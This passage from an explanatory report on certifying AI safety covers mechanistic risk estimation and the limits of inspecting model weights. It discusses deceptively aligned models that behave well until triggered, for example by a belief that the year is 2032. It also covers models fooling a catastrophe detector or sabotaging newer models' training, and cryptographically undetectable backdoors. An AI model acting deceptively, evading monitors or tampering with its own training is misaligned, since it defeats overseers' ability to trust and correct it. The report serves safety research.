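The argument for the principle is that when a simple estimate is wrong, there is a reason. Suppose a simple estimate is that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Someone testing the circuit on random inputs needs about 10,000 samples to notice the difference. The difference might arise because only 10 of the inputs affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator that has this explanation can check all 1,024 combinations and calculate the exact probability.

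Using a model's structure can reduce the number of samples needed by far more when the event is rare. ARC describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of 1 in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

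This calculation uses the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. If the three conditions have a common cause, they might always occur together. The true probability would then be 1 in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Coordinated misbehaviour would make them occur together, so a safety certificate that missed such a connection could greatly understate the risk.

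Winer accepts that such arguments can fail. ARC claims that whenever one does, a better argument accounts for the failure, and someone could give that argument to the estimator as advice. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a reviewer who hasn't found the better argument. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise conjecture, but researchers can still test it on particular kinds of network.

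### Cumulant propagation by hand

ARC's main method so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order ones are the variances, which measure how widely each quantity varies, and the covariances, which measure how pairs of quantities vary together. The third-order ones measure lopsidedness and relations among three quantities. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, all cumulants beyond the second order are zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

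Suppose the input x to the absolute-value network, y = relu(x) + relu(−x), comes from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first unit then has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and by symmetry so does the second. Means always add, so the mean of y is exactly 2/√(2π), or about 0.798.

The variance of each unit is the average of relu(x)² minus the square of the mean. The average of relu(x)² is 0.5, half the average of x², and the square of the mean is 0.159, so the variance is 0.341. If the units were independent, their variances would add up to 0.682.

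But the units are not independent, because when one is positive the other is 0. The average of their product is therefore 0, and their covariance is 0 − 0.159 = −0.159. The variance of a sum includes the covariance twice, which gives

0.6817 − 0.3183 = 0.3634

This is the true variance of y. Presuming independence gave nearly twice this value, and the correction came from the weights, which multiply x by 1 in one unit and by −1 in the other.

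Now suppose that an output above 3 counts as a failure. This happens when x is above 3 or below −3, which has a probability of 0.0027. A simple estimate treats y as normal with the mean and variance just calculated:

| What the estimate uses | Estimated probability that y exceeds 3 |
|---|---|
| Mean, and the variance for independent units | 0.0038 |
| Mean and true variance | 0.00013 |
| Mean, true variance and a correction for the third cumulant | 0.0012 |
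| Exact calculation | 0.0027 |

With the true variance, the estimate is about 20 times too low, because it uses a symmetric bell curve and y has a long right tail. Including the third cumulant restores part of the tail. The first estimate is the closest of the three only because its variance is too large, which makes up for the missing tail. A reviewer who didn't know the exact answer could not tell that these two errors had offset each other by chance.

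Multiplying by weights and adding changes cumulants by exact rules, but relu creates new cumulants of every order, so a program has to leave some out. ARC's program also approximates relu by a series of polynomials, which gives a series for the covariance. If the program keeps only the first term, it gets a covariance of −0.25 in the small network instead of the correct −0.159. The series converges slowly here because the two units receive x and −x, which are perfectly negatively correlated. In a wide network with random weights, most pairs of units are weakly correlated, so the later terms soon become negligible.

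### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks like the absolute-value network, but larger. The networks had n units per layer, random weights, and inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. A unit in such a network adds up many weakly related numbers, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and its higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider. If the program tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

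Each extra order requires much more computation. At a width of 256, a layer has about 65,000 entries in its covariance table, 17 million in its third-order table and 4.3 billion in its fourth-order table, although many entries are duplicates. From the third order on, a compressed representation reduces the running time by a factor of about n.

A forward pass through a network of width n takes about n² multiplications, and getting the error down to ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² passes, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best cumulant propagation method needs only about n/ε² when ε is small enough. For a width of 256 and an error of 1 in 1,000, these formulas give 66 billion steps for sampling and 256 million for cumulant propagation, ignoring constant factors.

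Cumulant propagation also outperformed sampling in experiments. For networks with a width of 256 and 4 hidden layers, it did better over computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With 8 hidden layers, however, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

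The results for rare events matter most for a certificate. Wu and colleagues made the last step of the network output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. A tester who runs 5,695 forward passes will usually see no event rarer than about 1 in 5,700, and would do better to guess zero. With the same amount of computation, cumulant propagation estimated some probabilities 100 times smaller, about 1 in 570,000, with a relative error under 30%. It kept an advantage down to nearly 1 in 57 million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero. The illustrative harm budget allows each task a risk of 1 in 100 trillion, which is almost two million times smaller than 1 in 57 million.

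A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it doesn't need a safety certificate. The proofs also assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows, and they cover polynomial activations rather than relu, which the experiments used. Depth hurts the method more than it hurts sampling, and in narrow networks tracking more cumulants can increase the error. The method uses fewer arithmetic operations than sampling but often took longer to run, largely because the researchers had not optimised parts of the program. They expect better programming to fix this.

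The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimate each time training changes the weights. ARC expects that step to be much harder.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

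ARC had already tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from trained networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They chose eight simple kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often the model would rank a particular token first. They used 4.3 billion forward passes to measure the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 forward passes.

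Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in testing and then corrects for the change. Suppose a certain word appears in 1 prompt in a million, and a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of the prompts that contain it and to no others. A tester can put the word in every prompt, estimate the 10% rate from a few hundred runs, and multiply it by 1 in a million to get an overall probability of 1 in 10 million. To find tokens that made the target output more likely, Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. One method treated each position in the text separately, while the other also considered combinations of tokens.

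The other two methods extrapolated from numbers inside the model. Quadratic logit decomposition split the final layer's activity on each sampled input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. It assumed that the two parts are independent, so 65,000 samples gave 4.3 billion combinations. The simplest method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

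Both kinds of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, and the bell curve method did barely better than guessing a constant. The version that ignored combinations did better on the smaller models, and the other version did better on the larger ones.

So methods that search for failures beat those that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, but a search works only if it finds a failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to forge convincing documents from 2032, down to the name of the president. An estimator might need only a distribution of documents with these details chosen at random, some of which would convince the model. It could then find, for example, that three units each respond to a detail and that the model misbehaves if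 all three are active. Nobody has an estimator that can do this in a trained language model. Even quadratic logit decomposition breaks ARC's rule, since it takes the distribution of each part from samples.

Its presumption of independence is also doubtful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that the method makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. In the absolute-value network, x and y are uncorrelated, yet x determines y completely. Treating them as independent gives a chance of about 1 in 1,100 that x is above 3 while y is below 1, although this can't happen.

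Parulekar and Liu replace this step with a method that approaches a rare event in stages. A probability of 1 in a billion, for instance, is equivalent to passing nine successive thresholds, each with a 1 in 10 chance. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied on the 2-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A certificate needs the heavier penalty, but a method that overestimates on small models may not do so on a large one.

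For larger models, researchers have estimated the probability of rare failures by sampling answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that a single answer can be misleading, since Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Both methods need fewer samples than ordinary testing, but they still depend on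 producing the failure.

In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on mechanistic estimates for networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which had been trained. It doesn't appear to have published a result for fully trained networks since its May 2026 paper.

### What a frontier model would still need

Training creates relations that low-order cumulants don't capture. Suppose three units each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the other two. Any two of them are independent, so the covariance between any two is zero. An estimator that uses no cumulants beyond covariances would give a 1 in 8 chance that all three equal 1, but the true chance is 1 in 4. A trigger that depends on ten units might show up only in tenth-order cumulants, and a layer of 256 units has about 10²⁴ of those.

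ARC therefore wants to give the estimator advice about which relations matter. A second program would run alongside training and update the advice whenever the weights change. It might take as long as the training itself, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe. The advice could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable to people, whereas the compact proofs described earlier need a person to understand the network.

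Researchers mostly don't know how to find and express this advice. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks the first, that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that if the approach fails, ARC has a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

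The estimator also needs a description of the inputs. A bell curve has a formula, but people know the prompts that a language model receives, such as requests for help with homework, only through examples. Winer would therefore learn how common different prompts are from samples, reasoning that training may have shaped the model to look good to people, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This seems reasonable for homework questions, but less convincing for an attacker's prompts, or for web pages and messages written by other AI systems, which someone may have optimised to cause a failure.

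The choice of input distribution can determine the answer. For example, if x is standard normal, the extra unit relu(x − 1000) that someone might add to the absolute-value network has less than a 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of being active. If x has a standard deviation of 500 instead of 1, the chance is 2.3%.

Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that might occur in use. If no input is more than a million times as likely in use as in the wide distribution, the failure rate in use is at most a million times the rate under the wide distribution. But to fit the same harm budget, the estimate would then have to be 1 in 10²⁰ per task instead of 1 in 10¹⁴. The definition of catastrophe would also have to exclude anything the model might do by accident on the many strange inputs in such a distribution.

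That definition of catastrophe has to be mathematical. ARC proposes a catastrophe detector, a program that takes the model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. It suggests building the detector from several copies of a language model that investigate whether an output is suspicious. The model and the detector together form one larger computation, whose average output is the estimated probability of catastrophe.

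But a model cleverer than the detector might fool it, and the estimate would then be the probability of only those catastrophes that the detector recognises. ARC says it has an approach to this problem but has concentrated on estimating the probability. The detector also has the same problems as any other specification of harm.

Agents add a further problem because they run the same weights many times, and their early outputs affect their later ones. ARC expects even random networks that reuse their weights this way to be much harder to analyze than the MLPs it has studied.

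### Training against the estimate

Researchers could use a good estimator to make a model safer as well as to judge it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the results on sampled inputs, so a failure that never occurs in the samples doesn't affect the training. ARC proposes mechanistic training, which would adjust the weights to reduce the estimated probability of failure. A developer could then remove the failure in the 2032 model without ever producing a document that triggers it. Wu and Hilton note that mechanistic training with importance sampling amounts to the usual practice of training on failures that red-teamers find. Estimates that don't rely on finding failures could reduce risks that this practice misses.

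The only demonstration so far is small. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their method is reliable only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Sampling errors also tend to cancel out over many steps, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time.

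Errors in the estimate would matter more if it were used in safety training. Training that lowers the estimate may remove the danger, or it may find weights for which the estimate is too low. ARC recognises that the estimator would have to stay accurate under such training. A low estimate is also weaker evidence of safety if the developer has trained the model to lower it.

### What an estimate without a proved error can certify

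Unlike a sound bound, an estimate can be too low, and the reviewer may have no way to tell. If the rule for the absolute-value network had limited the probability that y exceeds 3 to 0.002, both estimates that use the true variance would have been within the limit, although the real probability is 0.0027.

ARC's theorems do limit the error, but only on average over networks with random weights. If the root mean squared error over all such networks is e, then at most 1 network in 10,000 has an error above 100e. To support a limit of 1 in 100 trillion this way, e would have to be below 1 in 10 quadrillion. Even then, the 1 in 10,000 chance of having a network with a larger error would use up the whole illustrative budget for a year. Training also selects a model's weights rather than drawing them at random, and it may select for properties that make the estimate wrong.

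Researchers could test an estimator by comparing its answers with sampling wherever the probabilities are large enough to measure. With 17 billion samples, as Wu and colleagues used, they could check events as rare as about 1 in a billion. But the certificate needs much smaller probabilities. A reviewer who trusted the estimator on those because it was right about more common events would be assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones, which is the assumption that mechanistic estimates were supposed to avoid.

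An unproved estimate is still useful for refusing a certificate. If it puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and identifies the units responsible, the reviewer can look for inputs that activate them, and one real failure is enough to refuse the certificate. The estimate can also show which parts of a network most need a proof. A low estimate is weaker evidence for granting a certificate, though it could justify some of the prior confidence that Littlewood and Strigini showed testing can't provide.

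A reviewer can repeat the calculation, but would also have to check the advice that goes into it. ARC doesn't require advice to be verifiable. It argues that some facts about a network, such as that training happened to pick an unusually bad set of weights, have no short proof, so the estimator has to use them without verification. A version with verifiable advice would allow the estimator to run longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, which means a trillion times as long for a model with one trillion weights. ARC doesn't expect that much extra computation to be feasible in practice. With unverified advice, the certificate would depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the advice, most likely the developer, unless the reviewer had watched the training.

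## What a model's weights can conceal from an inspector

A reviewer who has a model's weights can work out what the network does on any given input, but finding out whether some input leads to a catastrophe is much harder. No single method can answer such questions for every possible program. A method exists for one network with limited input, but it would take far too long. Someone who controls the training may also be able to hide the answer deliberately.

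### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can always be right.

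Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. If a property concerns a program's behaviour rather than its text, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly sort all programs by it. Anyone can check whether a program has more than 100 lines, but no general method can tell whether a program ever prints the number 7. If we add an instruction to print 7 at the end of a program that prints nothing, the new program prints 7 exactly when the old one stops, so a reliable detector of 7s would solve Turing's problem.

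In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the same argument with harm in place of the number 7. They imagine a program that runs another program to the end and then harms people. A checker that could always predict harm could also determine whether the other program stops, which no program can do for every program. They conclude that no program can reliably contain a superintelligence, by which they mean letting it act only when it will do no harm. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world.

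The proof shows that no checker is right about every program, but a reviewer needs an answer about only one. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 tiny programs, with five internal states each, would run forever, but they had not proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

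A forward pass is also much simpler than an arbitrary program, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. An agent could in principle run forever, but a safety claim covers a limited period, in which the agent makes a limited number of forward passes on computers with limited memory. Someone could in theory check every state the system might reach, so Rice's theorem is not the obstacle. The check is impractical because the number of possible states of a single gigabyte of memory is 1 followed by about 2.4 billion zeros.

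The reviewer may also reject any system that nobody can prove safe. A checker that does this never approves a dangerous program, and Rice's theorem implies only that it will reject some safe ones. It could approve the absolute-value network. But suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does harm if it finds one. The checker would have to reject this program, because nobody knows whether such a number exists.

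Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. They may be right, and the fact that verifiers can handle only small networks gives them some support. But this is a prediction about which useful systems people will be able to analyse, and the theorem doesn't imply it.

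### The number of possible inputs

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is only a page or two of text. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had tested 10²⁰ inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered about one input in 10⁴⁸⁸². Excluding nonsense would still leave 10¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each position.

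A proof can be short even when it covers many inputs. The absolute-value network accepts infinitely many values of x, but two cases cover them all. A reviewer can do something similar for a larger network if its structure allows one argument to cover many inputs. Exact verification is NP-complete, but real networks may be easier to verify than the worst case. This depends partly on who made them, because a developer can use cryptography to build a program whose structure nobody else can find.

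### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a network that decides on loans. The network is accurate whenever the bank tests it. But the company has a secret key, which it can use to alter the last few digits of any application so that the network approves the loan.

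The paper proves different results for an inspector who can only query the network and one who has all its weights. If the inspector can only query it, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. As long as nobody can forge them, an inspector without the key has no feasible way of finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so more testing doesn't help. Even someone who has seen many inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one without the key. This result doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from an inspector who reads the weights.

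The results on backdoors hidden from an inspector with the weights cover only two simple kinds of network, both with a single layer of random units. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector who has the weights, the data and those random numbers can do hardly better than guess whether there is a backdoor. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random network of connections. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography but unproven.

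These backdoors may give the trainer less power than the bank example suggests. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better. This does little to help a reviewer, because the bank is then exposed to everyone.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the results to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer compresses the input using fixed random weights, the later layers stretch or shrink distances only within limits, and the inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range. The trainer gets a secret list of changes that barely alter the output when added to any input. Under standard assumptions, nobody else can find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Unlimited computing power doesn't help much in detecting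 the backdoor, because networks with and without it have almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, the best possible detector has an advantage of only about 1%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Such a backdoor makes different inputs look alike, so it might get a dangerous file past a filter. It doesn't make a network carry out a chosen action, and it doesn't apply to the transformers used for language. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this flaw can exist without anyone having planted it, since networks of this type without a backdoor also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, although nobody can feasibly find those pairs.

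An undetectable backdoor can force a sound verifier, one that never approves a bad network, to reject good networks too. Suppose that an efficient verifier approved 90% of the honest networks from some training method. It would also have to approve nearly 90% of the backdoored ones, because otherwise its approvals could be used to tell the two groups apart. A sound verifier approves none of the backdoored networks, so it can approve almost none of the honest ones. Avoiding this requires giving the verifier information beyond the finished network, such as evidence of how the developer trained it.

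### Obfuscation and language models

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this idea. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Mike Winer of ARC writes that most cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation is possible. If someone applied it to a network, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

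*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows that if developers obfuscate their networks in this way after training, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that an inspector with all the weights can't detect. The result holds for any training method. It extends to language models if we also assume there is a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text.

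However, the result compares two obfuscated networks, one with a backdoor and one without. It doesn't show that either looks like an ordinary trained network, so a reviewer could refuse to certify obfuscated models. The method is also far too inefficient for practical use, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes.

Researchers have also built a backdoor into a transformer language model without this kind of obfuscation. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient attacker can trigger it without the key, even with full access to the weights, but the backdoor is not fully undetectable. Red-teaming would therefore miss it, but a reviewer might notice that part of the network looked strange and refuse to certify the model.

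| Result | Networks covered | What the inspector has | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, using signatures | Any | Outputs only | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, using random numbers | Two kinds with one layer of random units | Weights and training data | Lattice problems, or finding hidden groups, are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any that the developer obfuscates after training | Weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
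| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using its power |

The one-way functions in the table are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is thought to be an example, because nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the product.

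A developer could try to catch a backdoor's trigger when it arrives instead of finding the backdoor in advance. ARC studied this approach in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), for the case where the trigger is a random input. A defender with unlimited computing power can train several new models on the suspect model's outputs and flag any input on which the suspect model disagrees with the majority. This works if the original and backdoored models differ on a small enough share of inputs, which for a trillion-weight model means much less than about one in a trillion. But a defender with realistic computing power can't succeed in general if the model could be obfuscated.

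### Models that nobody tampered with

All these theorems involve an adversary who chooses the weights or the random numbers. Ordinary training has no secret key and only adjusts the weights so that the model does better on examples. Such training seems very unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated circuit by accident, so the theorems don't show that an honestly trained model has hidden triggers, or that inspecting one is hopeless.

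The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that such an accident is unlikely, but argues that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers still can't explain most of what large networks do, even though nobody designed them to be confusing. ARC is concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. Such a model resembles one with a backdoor, except that its trigger is whatever convinces it that training is over.

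The analogy treats training as an adversary. ARC admits that an adversary without limits always wins, and that any particular limit may be unrealistic. For example, ARC's run-time defence relies on the trigger being random, but a deceptive model would choose its moment by reasoning. New models trained to replace it might also become deceptive for the same reasons. So an honestly trained model is hard to inspect at present because current methods are limited. Better methods might overcome that difficulty, but they couldn't overcome a backdoor backed by a cryptographic proof.

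The assumption that no adversary interferes with training is strong, and the simplest way to break it is to tamper with the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the training labels, which mark some inputs as triggers. If ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from 10,000 labeled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the rule just as well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, training can't install it.

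Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When the secret made learning the rule equivalent to solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This result is of limited help to a reviewer because it requires labelled examples of the trigger. These might come from red-teaming or from investigating an incident, but before the first consequential run there has been no incident, and red-teaming may have found nothing. Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing the rule from examples, not detecting the backdoor or finding a first trigger. It also excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret key, or who control the weights or random numbers directly.

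A compromised developer could control all of these. One dishonest employee with access to the random numbers might be enough, and the certificate has to convince people who have no reason to trust that employee. A model that influences its own training, for example by writing the training software or selecting the data, could also act as the adversary in these theorems if it were capable enough and wanted to. Delaney and colleagues noted that companies' internal models often have access to training infrastructure, and Winer lists sabotaging the training of a newer model among the risks that ARC wants to estimate.

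### Watching the training

Information that is hard to recover from finished weights may be easy to get during training. In the full-weight backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The reviewer could therefore supply those numbers, or several organisations could generate them together, using a method that keeps them random if at least one participant is honest. The developer would then prove that it had followed the agreed procedure.

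Proving that a model was trained by a given procedure takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also works only if someone other than the trainer set the procedure. A company that sells its expertise both designs and runs the procedure, so a proof that it followed its own design wouldn't show that the design was honest. The reviewer can't rely on a little extra training to remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive it.

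ARC plans a more ambitious use of the training process, in which its estimator would receive advice that records structure in the network as it forms. ARC notes that its own theoretical backdoor would be easy to spot with the attacker's secret key, and hopes a record of training could likewise expose a deceptive model. Winer thinks it would be completely infeasible to extract everything a model knows from the finished weights, but probably possible to collect each fact as the model learns it.

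He illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. A short program containing the rules of the games and the training method, together with some random numbers, describes the network completely. But the only way to use that description is to repeat the training. ARC would like a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to use, and doesn't yet know how to produce such a series.

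The record would also have to be complete. Saving all the weights of a trillion-weight model after each of a million updates would take 2 million terabytes. Storing only the code, data and random numbers would take much less space, but the reviewer would have to pay for a second training run to recover the weights. Later analysis cannot make up for a record that starts too late or that the model has been able to edit.

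### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan assumes that whenever a network does something surprising, there is an explanation to record. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an outrageous coincidence always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this idea as a precise conjecture about circuits.

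The circuits are reversible, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. Each takes 3n bits (zeros and ones) and returns 3n bits. A circuit C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture claims that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
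- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that scrambles its input like a random shuffle. When n is 10, a circuit has P if no input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten zeros. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros, and in a scrambling circuit each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. On average about 1,024 of them will, and the chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit does have P, and the explanation is short, because flipping turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some short explanation, even if it is much less obvious.

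P has the same form as many safety claims, which is that no input of one kind leads to an output of another. If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit without the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The actual conjecture is much weaker because it allows V to make mistakes. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

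The mistakes matter for a certificate. ARC describes a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ arrangements of the scrambled bits matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of breaking the property, so the property holds with probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit that has the property, and ARC expects that pointing out the unchanged bits would be enough for V to accept. But V would then probably also accept the other 63% of these circuits, which lack the property, so its approval would show that the property is plausible but fall far short of proving it.

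The conjecture also doesn't include a method for finding the advice. If a circuit has been deliberately obfuscated, finding the advice might be infeasible for everyone except its maker, who could hand over the original circuit and the random numbers used to disguise it. This is another reason to collect explanations during training.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. It shows that very wide networks with random weights behave almost like random functions if the average output of each unit is zero. Ordinary ReLU doesn't meet this condition. Its average output is about 0.399 when its input is standard normal, and different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU fixes this. The surprising property in this version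 of the conjecture is that no input in a chosen set gives an output whose numbers are all negative.

Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says a refutation might make it give up its belief that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction, unless the conjecture failed because of a flaw in how ARC stated it. Neither answer would settle whether a particular trained model can be certified, because the conjecture concerns random circuits and an adversary may have tampered with the model.

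### Networks built to be analysed

Developers could instead train networks that are easier to analyse. One method is to limit how strongly the output can respond to the input. Suppose the output can change by at most twice as much as the input. If a filter's score is 1 above its threshold, no input change smaller than 0.5 can push the score below it. The reviewer gets this guarantee without examining any cases. Such a limit would also rule out the earlier zigzag network made of ten copies of f, whose output changes up to 1,024 times as fast as its input.

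The limit can reduce accuracy if the task needs sharp distinctions, although Bogdanov and colleagues cite work in which it improved results. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the 2026 verification competition give some idea of the possible loss. A user who rejected every unproved answer would lose about a fifth of the correct answers from the classifier built to withstand small changes, and almost two fifths from the one built to withstand larger changes.

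Restricting only some of a network's layers can also leave room for a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoored networks have such restrictions on every layer except the first, which contains the backdoor. The restrictions on the other layers help protect the secret, because they force anyone looking for a similar pair of inputs to solve the hard problem in the first layer. A developer who builds a network for analysis therefore has to restrict every part where something could be hidden, including the random numbers the network starts from.

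## Making the certificate hold for the program on the GPUs

A proof or estimate derived from a model's weights describes a mathematical function in which every sum is exact. The program that computes this function splits the work across dozens of GPUs and rounds almost every number. To issue a certificate, the reviewer also has to show that the program's outputs stay close enough to the function's, and that the GPUs are running that program.

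### Dividing a model among GPUs

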